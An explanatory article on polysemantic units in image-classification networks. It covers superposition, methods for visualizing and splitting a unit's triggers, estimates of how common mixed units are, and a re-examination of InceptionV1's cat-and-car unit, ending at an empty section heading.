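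These detectors were averages of activations across many units, so the experiment doesn't directly show what any single unit does. But it does show how a network can respond the same way to two things that share no ordinary concept. If a curved red line next to something white drives the detector in both cases, the detector has a single meaning that English has no word for. Olah and colleagues rejected this sort of explanation for their cat-and-car unit, but Cammarata has since revived it. An experimenter who thinks of a possible shared feature can test it by removing it from pictures of A and B.

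Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on the definition of "meaning". Tigges and colleagues classify a neuron mainly by its role, which they infer from the neurons that drive it and those that use its output. On that view, a unit that responds to both dogs and trucks could have one meaning if later layers treat the two responses the same way, but would have two if later layers use other units to distinguish dogs from trucks and then process them differently. They conclude that most neurons in their model have few roles, but accept that some are polysemantic.

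### Random combinations of units

The usual evidence that a unit has one meaning is that its top-activating images look alike. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already given a reason to distrust this evidence. They scored each image by v·c, where c is the list of a layer's activations for that image and v is a list of weights. If v is 1 for one unit and 0 for the others, the score is that unit's activation. They compared such lists with lists of random weights, which mix all the units in the layer.

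Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions, which are random weighted combinations of a layer's units, in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet. For each unit or direction, they looked at the test images with the highest scores. The top images for random directions shared recognizable properties, just as those for single units did. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents.

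They already describe something like a mixture in the digit images. They describe one unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one.

A random direction combines thousands of units, so it is unlikely to be a detector for one thing. Its highest-scoring images may look alike simply because similar photographs have similar codes. If one photograph of a white dog scores very highly, other photographs of white dogs probably will too. The same could happen with a polysemantic unit, particularly if one of its triggers is slightly stronger than the rest. Similar top images are therefore weak evidence against polysemanticity.

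Szegedy and colleagues made the comparison informally, judging short rows of images by eye without counting how often units and random directions seemed meaningful. David Bau and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in 2017, which *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) summarizes as showing that units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. *Feature Visualization* falls between the two, reporting that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do.

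There is also reason to expect single units to be special, because each one sets its own negative totals to zero and the network does nothing similar to a random combination of units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that steps like this make the directions of single units "privileged", and so meaningful to study. That doesn't guarantee that each unit has a single meaning.

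### Superposition and other explanations

Polysemanticity is an observation about what activates a unit, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. In this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own overlapping combination of units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) calls superposition "one potential cause" of polysemanticity.

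For example, suppose a layer of four units represents six unrelated features, and each feature activates a different pair of units. Four units form exactly six pairs, and each unit belongs to three, so every unit responds to three unrelated features. A later unit can still detect the feature assigned to units 1 and 2 by adding their activations and subtracting 1. If each active unit outputs 1, the result is 1 when that feature is present. When any other single feature is present, the result is 0 or −1, and the later unit outputs zero.

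The scheme fails when features occur together. If one feature activates units 1 and 3 while another activates units 2 and 4, all four units are active, and the later unit wrongly detects the feature assigned to units 1 and 2. Superposition is therefore most useful for features that rarely occur together. The scheme also depends on the later unit setting negative totals to zero, since otherwise its output could be nonzero when its feature is absent.

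*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks. Olah and colleagues give an example from a full-sized network, a circuit in InceptionV1. One layer contains a unit that seems to detect only cars, by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. They argue that the network was able to separate cars from dogs, because it had already done so in the earlier layer, but mixed them anyway. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers could still distinguish them.

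Superposition is a special case of the distributed code that *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* proposed for unit 22. It adds that there are more features than units, and polysemantic units can occur without that. Suppose feature A gives two units the activations (2, 1) and feature B gives them (1, 2). Both units respond to both features. But if the amounts of A and B are p and q, the activations are u₁ = 2p + q and u₂ = p + 2q, so

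p = (2u₁ − u₂)/3

q = (2u₂ − u₁)/3

A later layer can recover both amounts exactly, even when A and B occur together. There are only as many features as units, but the features don't correspond one-to-one to the units.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways in which this kind of separation between the two ideas could arise. One is that features fail to line up with units, either because training gives too little incentive or because the computation requires a mixture. For example, a network can multiply two numbers using

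xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Units that help compute the first square respond when either x or y is large. They respond to a single quantity, x + y, but look polysemantic to someone who thinks in terms of x and y separately.

Another possibility is that a network doesn't represent features as directions. If it did, multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number should make its features stronger or weaker without changing which ones are present. The post cites an experiment from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* in which scaling one layer of InceptionV1 changed what later layers represented. The remaining possibility is that a network memorizes data in a dense code, much as a computer file stores a picture, with no meaningful features to find. According to the post, the known constructions of this kind are too extreme for ordinary training to produce, and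 superposition is still the likely cause of much of the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

Bricken and colleagues give another reason why units might combine things without superposition. Suppose a network has only one unit, which is either on or off, to predict which of four equally common things, A, B, C or D, a picture shows. If the unit is on only for A, the network can be certain about A but has to give each of the other three a probability of one third. If it is on for A and B, the network gives the right answer a probability of one half every time. The average probability of the right answer is 50% either way, but training usually minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which penalizes low probabilities more heavily. The average penalty is about 0.82 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so training favours the mixed unit.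 This isn't superposition, because the unit's output is the same for A and B, and the network has no other information to separate them.

The cause affects which remedies can work. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* recommends applying dimensionality reduction to activations from many images to find better directions than those of single units. In the example with two features and two units, suitable directions could separate the features completely. But a technique such as PCA finds at most as many directions as there are units, so it could not give each of the six features in the four-unit example its own direction.

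## Later methods for separating and counting a unit's triggers

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* varied its pictures by starting each search from a different average of photographs. This was not enough for unit 22, where the searches ended on nearly the same picture wherever they began. Researchers have since tried other sources of variety, such as an image generator or a penalty on similar pictures. Some have kept the clusters of photographs but use them to separate the unit into parts instead of visualizing it.

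### Searching through an image generator

Later in 2016, Nguyen and colleagues stopped adjusting pixels directly. They took a generator, a network that two of them had trained earlier to turn a photograph's fc6 code back into the photograph, and adjusted the code that goes into it. The search looks for

y* = arg max over y of [ a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

where y is a list of 4,096 numbers, G(y) is the picture the generator draws from that list, a is the activation of the unit under study, and λ is 0.005. The backward calculation runs from the unit to the picture, as usual, and then on through the generator to the list. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

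The generator was trained to make pictures that had pixels close to those of the original photograph, that produced similar activations in CaffeNet, and that another network could not distinguish from real photographs. To find out how much of the pictures' realism came from the generator, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks on 2,000 classes each. Half of the classes contained ordinary photographs, and the other half contained altered versions of the same photographs. For one network they cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled them, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the image. With the same generator, the pictures made for the altered classes' units showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail. The generator can evidently draw things that were not in its training data if they strongly activate the unit. All of these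 were class-output units, though, so the test is weaker evidence about hidden units.

For hidden units in CaffeNet, the generator's pictures and MFV's often led to the same conclusion about what a unit detects. This mildly supports the 2016 pictures, because the generator search doesn't start from averaged photographs. The generator did worse on the faces of people and animals. In a scene-recognition network, its pictures for a hidden unit known to respond to television screens showed people on television, which an earlier method based on real photographs had missed.

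Even with a generator, repeated searches still tended to give the same picture. Activating two class-output units at once sometimes produced more variety. The American lobster and candle units together produced people eating a lobster from a plate, and the prison and candle units produced a prison at night. Nguyen and colleagues count these as new facets. But the diners may come more from the candle unit than from the lobster unit, since people photograph candles on dinner tables. Only measuring the lobster unit's own activation would show whether it responds to the scene.

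### Sampling instead of climbing

In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the climb to a single peak with a process that keeps moving. Each step changes the image x as follows:

x_new = x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + noise

The ε₁ term moves the image towards ordinary images of any kind. The ε₂ term moves it towards images that satisfy the condition c, such as being classified as a cardoon or, for a hidden unit, producing a high activation. The noise lets the process leave one peak and reach another. Ordinary activation maximization has no noise term, which Nguyen and colleagues say makes its images less varied.

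In the two-trigger example, suppose an ideal sampler draws each image with a probability proportional to exp(score). Unit A outputs whichever of its triggers is stronger, and its peaks have scores of 2.25 and 1. The sampler would draw the weaker peak 29% as often as the stronger one, since exp(−1.25) is 0.29, so a modest number of samples would reveal both. Unit B adds its triggers up, so the sampler would draw the blend most often. It would also draw the first trigger alone 37% as often as the blend and the second alone 11% as often, whereas a climb on unit B never shows either trigger alone.

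The sampler was further from this ideal than its formula suggests. The version that gave the best pictures worked on the generator's code and added almost no noise (10⁻¹⁷). The variety in its pictures came mainly from a better model of what ordinary codes look like. The sampler turns the current code into a picture, runs the picture through AlexNet to get a new code, and moves the old code slightly towards the new one. More noise often made the pictures worse without making them change faster. The sampler also leaves out a correction step that exact sampling requires. How often a facet appears in its pictures therefore does not measure how much the unit responds to it.

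Nguyen and colleagues tried the sampler on unit 196 in AlexNet's conv5, which earlier work had identified as a face detector. The pictures it generated included several types of human face, dog faces, the windows of a house, and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. Although a house is not a face, its windows can resemble a pair of eyes, so the pictures fit a unit with one trigger, a rough facial layout, at least as well as they fit a polysemantic unit.

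### Optimizing several pictures together

*Feature Visualization* introduced a more direct way to get variety, which is to optimize several images at once and penalize them for resembling each other. Vogt gives the formula for this diversity term in a set of lecture slides. For each image, the computer first builds a table called a Gram matrix from the activations in one layer:

G(i, j) = sum over all positions of zᵢ · zⱼ

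Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the activations of channels i and j at the same position. The diversity term is

C = − Σ over pairs of images a ≠ b of (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

and the search adds C to the activations it is maximizing. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two tables, which is 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. An example notebook for Lucid, a software library for making such pictures, optimizes four images together and gives the penalty a weight of 100.

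A Gram matrix records which channels are active together but not where, because it sums over all positions. Moving a dog from left to right hardly changes it, so the search gains little by shifting the same object around and has to change the textures and parts in the picture.

This method can separate triggers that no choice of starting image can. Suppose a researcher optimizes two images together for unit B, with a penalty of w times the cosine similarity between their lists (x₁, x₂). The best pair is two copies of the blend if w is below 3.25, and one image of each trigger alone if w is above 3.25. But the penalty can also produce different pictures for a unit that responds only to the first trigger. With a large enough w, the second picture wouldn't activate that unit at all, so the pictures mean little unless the researcher also reports how strongly each one activates the unit.

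Cadena and colleagues built that check into their method. They maximize

Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where P(x) is how probable a separate model considers the image and d is the distance between two images in the activations of the layer before. They raise λ as far as they can while the average activation stays above 90% of its maximum. They use the smallest distance in the batch because the average is misleading. For a complex cell, which responds to stripes in any position, the average distance is greatest when half the images show one position and the other half show the opposite one. Maximizing the smallest distance spreads the images evenly over all positions. The diversity term adds up all pairs, so it may share the weakness of the average.

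In conv3_1, an early layer of the ImageNet network VGG-19, this raised the smallest distance between any two images by a factor of 2 to 100, depending on the unit. Units in a copy of the network with random weights tolerated much less variation, so the network had learned its tolerance in training. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background whatever the grid's position, angle or background colour, which shows that varied images don't necessarily mean a unit has several triggers.

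The 90% rule also misses some triggers. In the two-trigger example, the separate triggers give unit A activations of 4.5 and 2. Their average is 72% of the maximum, so the pair would fail the rule even though unit A has two peaks. The method works best for finding images that a unit responds to almost equally.

### Steering towards a named facet

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Some of its units respond to a photograph of a person, a drawing of them and their written name. A single picture can't show everything such a unit responds to, so Gabriel Goh developed "faceted" visualization from Chris Olah's work on diversity to draw each kind of trigger separately.

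According to akkapakasaikiran, in *Multimodal Neurons*, a set of slides on the work, the researcher first trains a simple detector to recognize one facet, such as faces or text, and then adds the detector to the objective. If the two scores are simply added, the search maximizes

a(x) + t · f(x)

where f is the detector's score and t is its weight. In the version of the two-trigger example where the triggers compete for space, unit B's preferred image shows only the first trigger. A detector for the second one raises its value from 2 to 2 + t, so the picture switches to the second trigger once t exceeds 1. A larger t would draw the second trigger even for a unit that ignored it. As with the diversity term, a face in the picture is evidence about the unit only if the unit's own activation is high.

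The researcher must also think of the facet beforehand. Detectors for faces and text will never reveal that a unit responds to trucks. *NeuroInspect* (2023) uses CLIP to steer the picture towards the name of a class. This makes it easier to try many possibilities, because the researcher only has to type a name instead of training a detector. The method still misses triggers that nobody names.

### Turning clusters into directions

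In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) took the 100 images that most strongly activate a unit in the network Inception V3 and clustered them by their activations, so nobody had to guess the facets. They then calculated a concept vector from each cluster. A concept vector is a direction in the layer's activations that mixes many units.

Their main example, unit 35, activated strongly for both apples and sports, and three of its top images showed mostly a net-like pattern. They report two concept vectors for the unit, and the highest-scoring images were of apples along one and sports along the other. The unit's own preferred image was hard to interpret, but the preferred images for the two vectors looked more like apples and sports. The images that activated unit 16, by comparison, formed a single cluster.

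This shows that the layer as a whole distinguishes apples from sports, even though unit 35 responds to both. It is weaker evidence about what unit 35 does. Averaging the codes of any set of apple photographs could give a direction along which other apples score highly, whether or not any single unit responds to both apples and something else. Only the selection of unit 35's top 100 images ties the directions to that unit.

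The net-like images got no vector of their own, which may be because three images in 100 are too few to form a cluster. But nets are common in sport, and shops often sell fruit in them, so the apple and sports images might also have nets in common. O'Mahony and colleagues' clusters can't rule this out, since images that share a small detail can still differ in most other ways. An experimenter could test it by removing the nets from the photographs.

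### Splitting a unit by what drives it

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) cluster the same kind of images by a different measure. For each of a unit's top images, they trace the activation back one step and record how much each unit in a lower layer contributed. K-means then groups the images by these contributions. Each group defines a "virtual" unit, which keeps only the part of the network that was active for its images. For example, they split a unit that responds to both hairy dogs and mazes into a dog unit and a maze unit. To check their splits, they use CLIP to measure how far apart the images in different groups are.

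In the simplest case, lower unit i contributes its activation times its weight, wᵢcᵢ. Suppose one lower unit detects fur and another detects parallel lines. If the contributions are (5, 0) for the dog images and (0, 5) for the maze images, the images form two clear groups, and the higher unit responds to dogs because of fur and to mazes because of parallel lines. If it responded to both because of one shared texture, the contributions might be (5, 0) for both, and the images would form one group however different they looked.

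This makes *PURE* more useful than MFV for deciding whether a unit has unrelated triggers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of the units that Dreyer and colleagues found near the end of ResNet-50. One responds to hedge mazes and toy terriers, another to lipstick and wild boars, and a third to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-dwelling birds. Hedges and terriers are both shaggy, and clock faces and combination locks are both dials with marks around the edge. Contributions from lower layers could show whether these resemblances help explain the units' responses.

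Splitting a unit into virtual units does not prove that it has unrelated triggers. K-means can produce several virtual units even if all the contributions are much alike. Related triggers can also reach a unit by separate routes. For example, a method that clusters contributions could well split a dog-head unit in InceptionV1 into one virtual unit for left-facing heads and another for right-facing heads.

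Bağcı and colleagues designed *DUNE* so that researchers could put the separated units back into the network and have it work as before. They collect the individual image positions where a unit is most active, so one photograph can supply several concepts. After clustering, they divide the unit's weights among subunits so that the subunits add up exactly to the original.

This is possible because the unit's total is a weighted sum. If w = w₁ + w₂, then w·c = w₁·c + w₂·c for every code c, so the later layers can receive the same total as before. The parts have to be added before any step that sets negative totals to zero. For example, 3 and −1 add up to 2, but they would add up to 3 if the −1 were set to zero first.

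A random division of the weights would also add up exactly, so an exact sum does not show that the split is good. In a good split, each subunit responds to one kind of thing. To test for this, Bağcı and colleagues adapt a measure from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). That measure represents a unit's top examples as points in the space of a separate image model, divides them into two clusters, and scores how different the clusters are. This is the polysemanticity score. A second score, for clarity, is high when all of a unit's examples are alike. On DINOv2, a large image network, *DUNE* had the best clarity score of the methods compared and the second-best polysemanticity score. Both scores depend on what the separate model treats as similar, so if it places lipstick far from wild boars, a unit that responded to some feature they share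 would still look polysemantic.

### From 31% to 85%

None of these methods shows how common polysemantic units are, because most of their examples are hand-picked. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) examined a random sample of 128 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes, and judged 31% of the sample to be polysemantic.

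Mu and Andreas used photographs in which people had labelled every object, part and colour, using 1,105 concepts in all. For each unit, they marked the pixels where its activation was in its top 0.5%. The computer then searched for the combination of concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matched those pixels. It scored each combination by dividing the number of pixels that both fit the combination and were marked for the unit by the number that did either. If a unit is active on 60 dog pixels and 40 truck pixels, and there are no other dogs or trucks, "dog" scores 0.6 and "dog or truck" scores 1. Mu and Andreas allowed up to ten concepts per combination, then read the combinations and decided whether the concepts in each belonged together.

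Even with ten concepts, the average score was only 0.099. The formulas describe a small part of what the units do, or describe it very roughly, so they may miss many unrelated triggers. The sample of 128 also gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

The share of units counted as polysemantic depends heavily on the list of concepts. Of the 88 units that were not counted as polysemantic, 28 had formulas whose concepts had no obvious connection in meaning. One unit's formula was cradle or bus or fire escape. Mu and Andreas noticed that all three have vertical rails, which the list did not include, and counted the unit as meaningful. If they had overlooked the common feature in all 28, they would have counted 53% of units as polysemantic instead of 31%. Some of the 40 units they did call polysemantic may also have had a common feature that they missed.

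Looking only at the top 0.5% of activations also leaves out most of a unit's behaviour, so *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) sorted each unit's activations into ranges, from weak to strong, and found a formula for each. In another hand-checked sample of 128 units, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in these ranges, while the rest responded only to related ones.

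Some increase is unavoidable, because each additional range is another chance to find an unrelated concept. Suppose each range independently had the 31% chance that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations. With n ranges, the share of polysemantic units would be

1 − 0.69ⁿ

which is 52% for two ranges, 84% for five and 98% for ten. The 2023 study used five. Real ranges are not independent, and weak activations may be more mixed than strong ones, so the close match is partly luck. But it shows that the 85% could be largely a result of looking five times, and that ten ranges would probably have given a higher figure still.

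*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis that repeats the 15% figure, describes a unit that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges of activation. (The thesis also gives the share of single-meaning units in Mu and Andreas's study as 85%, but their paper reports 69%.) Such a unit's multiple meanings matter only if the network uses its weaker responses. Tigges and colleagues found that removing most weak activations did little harm to a language model. If image networks are similar, the lower figure is more relevant.

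Free descriptions avoid a fixed list of concepts but require other choices. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) had one model write captions for a unit's top images and another summarize them into five possible concepts. An image generator then drew ten pictures of each concept, and the researchers ran these through the network to see which concept activated the unit most. This can expose a concept that only appears alongside the real trigger in photographs. They gave a unit several labels only if CLIP rated the labels' similarity at 0.81 or less, so the number of labels depends on that limit.

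Bai and colleagues also point out that a channel's top images depend on how one reduces its grid of activations to a single number. Suppose that, on a 7 by 7 grid, one photograph produces an activation of 10 at a single position and zero elsewhere, and another produces 1 everywhere. The first ranks higher by maximum (10 against 1), but the second ranks higher by average (1 against 0.2). A count based on maximums would therefore favour small, intense triggers over large, weak ones, and a count based on averages would do the opposite.

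### Scores instead of percentages

More recent studies often give each unit a score. Gupta and Kumar score each channel in ResNet-50 by multiplying three numbers: how clearly its top 50 image patches form clusters, how well the clusters match ImageNet-style class labels, and how easily CLIP can name each cluster. They compare each number with a baseline to allow for chance. Channels in the last stage of the network had higher scores than those in the previous stage.

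The baseline for the clusters has a flaw. Gupta and Kumar rotate all the points at random, which they say removes any real clusters. But a rotation leaves every distance between points unchanged, so the rotated clusters should be as clear as the originals. Yet they report that this part of the score perfectly separated real channels in the last stage from the baseline. The difference must have come from something other than the rotation, perhaps the random starting centres in k-means.

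The ranking of channels was also unstable. Rankings from 40 and 50 patches had a correlation of only about 0.42. For the part of the score that depends on naming, the correlation between results from two different text encoders was about 0.21.

In their most direct test, Gupta and Kumar took ten high-scoring channels, replaced the most active patch of an image with another patch, and measured the change in activation. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it. They take this as confirmation that the clusters matter. If a unit is polysemantic, however, a patch from the other cluster should work about as well, since both clusters come from the channel's strongest activations. Perhaps the pasted patch clashed with its new surroundings. The result is better evidence that the channel responds more strongly to one kind of patch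 in each image than that it has two independent triggers.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, report an average of 13 "concept atoms" per channel in ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family. This count doesn't necessarily mean extreme polysemanticity, because they asked a language model to describe each image patch in terms of 13 kinds of property, including colour, shape, material, position and brightness. A channel that responded only to ripe apples could collect "fruit", "red", "round" and "shiny". They also find polysemanticity lowest in the last stage, whereas Gupta and Kumar find it higher there than in the other stage they compare. The two studies use different networks and different definitions of polysemanticity. Gupta and Kumar's score is high only when clusters match class labels, and units near the output tend to follow the classes more closely, which could account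 for much of Gupta and Kumar's trend.

### Units that several networks share

These counts all come from networks that are fairly small by current standards. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) examined image models with up to 5 billion parameters. They looked for "Rosetta Neurons", units that behave alike in separately trained models, rather than judging units one at a time. They ran the same 50,000 images through two models and correlated every unit in one with every unit in the other. Two units count as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart.

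The number of matches grew roughly as N raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, where N is the number of units in the model. The models ranged from about 40,000 to about 600,000 units, a factor of 15. At a power of 0.6, the number of matched units would grow about fivefold over that range, so their share of all units would fall by about two-thirds. Untrained networks had very few matches and showed no such trend.

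Dravid and colleagues also found that the units shared across models became more selective in larger models and closer to having a single meaning, while the rest remained less selective. They explain this as the result of features competing for units. The features that most improve a model's predictions each get a unit nearly to themselves, and these features tend to be the same across models. Less useful features are combined in the same unit, and because the combinations vary between models, these units rarely match.

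On this account, most units in a large image model are mixtures, and the proportion rises with model size even as the number of clean units grows. But the falling share of matched units doesn't directly measure how many units are polysemantic. Two models trained on similar photographs could each develop a unit that responds to both cats and cars, and those two units would count as a match. A unit with one clear meaning could also have no match because the other model represents the same thing with several units.

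## The cat-and-car unit: two concepts or one shape

Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 (channel 55 in layer 4e, two layers before the last hidden layer) did more than any other unit to persuade researchers that polysemantic units exist. It responds strongly to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The unit is a good test of the third premise in the argument for two meanings, that nothing else the triggers have in common drives the unit. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the example famous, argued that the premise is false here because both triggers contain a V shape.

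### How it became the standard example

In 2017, *Feature Visualization* presented the unit as one of its "strange mixtures of ideas". Pictures made with the diversity term showed cats, foxes and cars, and the article described this as a sign that single units may not be the right parts of a network to study. Three years later, *Zoom In*, which Cammarata wrote with Chris Olah and others, added cats' legs to the list. Olah and colleagues considered whether a common feature might explain all these responses, but rejected the idea because the preferred images contained specific things, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers and the shiny front of a car.

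The example then spread beyond specialists. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, an article for newcomers, uses this unit to explain the term. Gupta and Kumar still introduced polysemanticity with cat faces and car fronts in August 2025.

Cammarata writes that examples like this convinced much of the field, including him, that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. If they do, researchers can learn almost nothing about how a network works from which concepts share a unit, and they have to separate the concepts before they can study the network. In practice, they train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, and study that instead. A good deal of later research therefore rested on a few examples that few people had rechecked.

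### Foxes, flames and fireboats

Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, went back to the unit with newer tools. According to *推翻一切！* (2026), a report on the essay from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, he found that fox faces, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat activate the unit. Round faces, balls and car wheels suppress it.

The suppression may not show in the unit's output, because the network sets negative totals to zero. A ball and a blank wall could both produce an output of zero even if the ball's total was far lower. To detect the difference, an experimenter has to read the total before that step. The photographs with the lowest totals inhibit the unit most, and reversing activation maximization produces synthetic images that do the same.

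These images help distinguish the two readings of the unit. If 4e:55 detected cats and cars, there would be no particular reason to expect its most inhibiting images to have anything in common. If it measures how pointed an outline is, they should be round, and they are. The wheels count against the older reading because wheels are parts of cars, but they don't refute it. Wheels are mostly hidden when a car is seen from the front, so a full round wheel might inhibit a detector for car fronts because it indicates a side view. Round-faced cats would be a better test, since a cat detector should respond to them and a V detector should not.

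A more general worry is that Vs are easy to find. Suppose 40% of photographs contain a V somewhere. Four unrelated triggers would all contain one by luck only 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). But a researcher looking for something in common will also notice circles, stripes, crosses and many other features. With 50 candidate features, each equally common and independent of the others, the chance that at least one fits all four triggers is about 73%. The same worry applies to the goggle-like circle that might explain unit 22 in CaffeNet.

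Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that this kind of mistake is common. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which several methods for explaining neural networks gave plausible results even when the networks had random weights.

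For 4e:55, a suitable control would repeat the search for a common shape on random directions in the same layer. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline in their study of a language model. If people also find a convincing shape for most random directions, the V is weak evidence. The inhibiting images already make a coincidental match less likely, because the explanation has to fit both ends of the unit's range. They help less if the researcher looked at both ends before settling on the V.

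### Why the pictures had whiskers

If the unit detects a V, the whiskers and fur in its preferred images are odd. Cammarata attributes them to the search, which raises the activation by any available route. ImageNet contains many animals (about 120 of its 1,000 labels are dog breeds), so the network has many units that respond strongly to animal parts. The pointed, furry face that people saw as a cat could have activated 4e:55 through those units as well as through simpler detectors of edges and corners, and so more strongly than a plain V would.

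This is plausible, but the whiskers very probably still raise the unit's activation, at least in the extreme images that the search produces. No ordinary regularizer favours whiskers. It is unclear how much they matter in ordinary photographs.

To get cleaner pictures, Cammarata's team tuned the regularizer to keep the search close to the activations that real photographs produce in the network. According to Leiphone, this removed much of the stray content. But, as with MFV's averaged photographs, it also makes it harder to tell which parts of the picture are due to the unit itself.

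### Editing the V out of the photograph

Altered photographs could distinguish between the two readings, as they could have for unit 22. The table below gives made-up totals for 4e:55, before the network sets negative totals to zero. V, cat and car are each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. In the last column, the shape and the objects all affect the total.

| Image | One shape: 4V − 2 | Two concepts: 4·cat + 4·car − 2 | Both: 2V + 2·cat + 2·car − 2 |
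|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face with a pointed outline | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Car front with a pointed outline | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cat's face with a rounded outline | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Car front with a rounded outline | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Plain V on a blank background | 2 | −2 | 0 |

All three readings predict the same results for the first two rows, so a collection of pointed cats and cars can't distinguish between them, however large it is. In the last column, a plain V and a rounded cat each bring the total only to zero. An experimenter who looked only at the unit's output would see no response to either and might wrongly conclude that neither the shape nor the cat matters. The experimenter should instead measure how much the total before the cut-off changes with each edit.

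A convincing test would round off the outlines of perhaps a hundred cat faces and a hundred car fronts while leaving the fur and headlights alone. Edits of the same size elsewhere in each picture would show how much any alteration lowers the unit's response. The experimenter should also try Vs that have nothing to do with cats or cars, such as tents, neckties and open scissors. If the unit responded weakly to most of those, a V would be at most one of several features required for a strong response. The experimenter should also check whether the cats' legs in *Zoom In* form a V, since two legs can but a single straight leg can't.

 

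Given the whiskers, a mixed result is quite possible. The unit would respond more strongly to pointed cats and cars than to round ones, but also more strongly to cats and cars than to a tent. That would partly support both explanations.

### The car among the dogs

*Zoom In* also presented a circuit as an example of superposition, because several dog units seemed to store a car feature for later units to recover. Cammarata now writes that it was the only such circuit he and his coauthors showed, and the only one he ever saw. He knows of no other published example.

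His team tested the circuit by tracing gradients and by ablation. Tracing gradients means calculating how much a small change in one unit's activation would change the activation of each later unit. Ablation means setting a unit's activation to zero and recording the effect on later units. The two methods can give different results. If a later unit's total input is well below zero, a small change doesn't affect its output, but removing a strong inhibiting input could activate it.

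They concluded that the supposed dog units respond to anything that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, as dogs in photographs often do and as a car does from the front. Leiphone attributes the misleading pictures to the number of dogs in the training data, which led nearly every search for an image that strongly activates these units to end at a dog. When the image shows a car, the units add the information that the car faces forwards and pass the signal to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

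Knowing which circuits the unit feeds doesn't settle the question, because a unit that stored both cars and dogs would also feed both circuits. Cammarata makes a stronger argument from how later units use the signal. A feature in superposition is useful only if some later unit reads the right combination of units, and Cammarata writes that "nothing reads that combination" for the car spread over the dog units. If that is right, the network was passing on a pose rather than storing a car in superposition.

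It is hard to prove that no later unit uses a combination, since many could each use it slightly. A more direct test would be to silence the supposed pose units and run photographs of cars from the front and side through the network. The later car units should then respond less, mainly to front views if the silenced units represent pose, and about equally to both views if they represent the car itself.

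### Ten units in place of 480

Even if both examples were misread, superposition could still occur elsewhere, particularly when a network is short of units. Cammarata tried to force it by cutting layer 3b of InceptionV1, an early layer with many curve detectors, from 480 units to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. No connections bypass this layer, so everything the later layers received had to pass through those ten units.

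Leiphone reports that all ten units were readable and each covered a broader range. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. Two others covered the various kinds of circle. If a shortage of units leads to superposition, the ten should have become mixtures of unrelated things.

The test is less severe than the 48-fold cut suggests, because curves are common. If two features each appear independently in half of all image patches, both are present in a third of the patches that contain either. If each appears in only 1% of patches, the figure is about one in 200. Superposition causes errors when features occur together, so it suits rare features much better than common ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, small networks with common features mostly kept the most useful ones and dropped the rest. A network that merged its curve detectors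 is therefore compatible with either view. Shrinking a late layer, where features are things like particular dog breeds, would be a harder test.

Cammarata also trained versions of a redesigned InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller versions had a single unit for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate units for particular kinds. This evidence is more relevant to superposition than the ten curve units are, though it depends on his judgement of what counts as readable.

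He also compared units with features from sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to separate what a unit mixes. According to Leiphone, the extracted features responded several times more broadly than the original units. The site suggests that the superposed features reported in recent years may be artefacts of the autoencoders. But the result could also reflect how those particular autoencoders were trained, so it is limited support for such a broad conclusion.

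### A readable last layer

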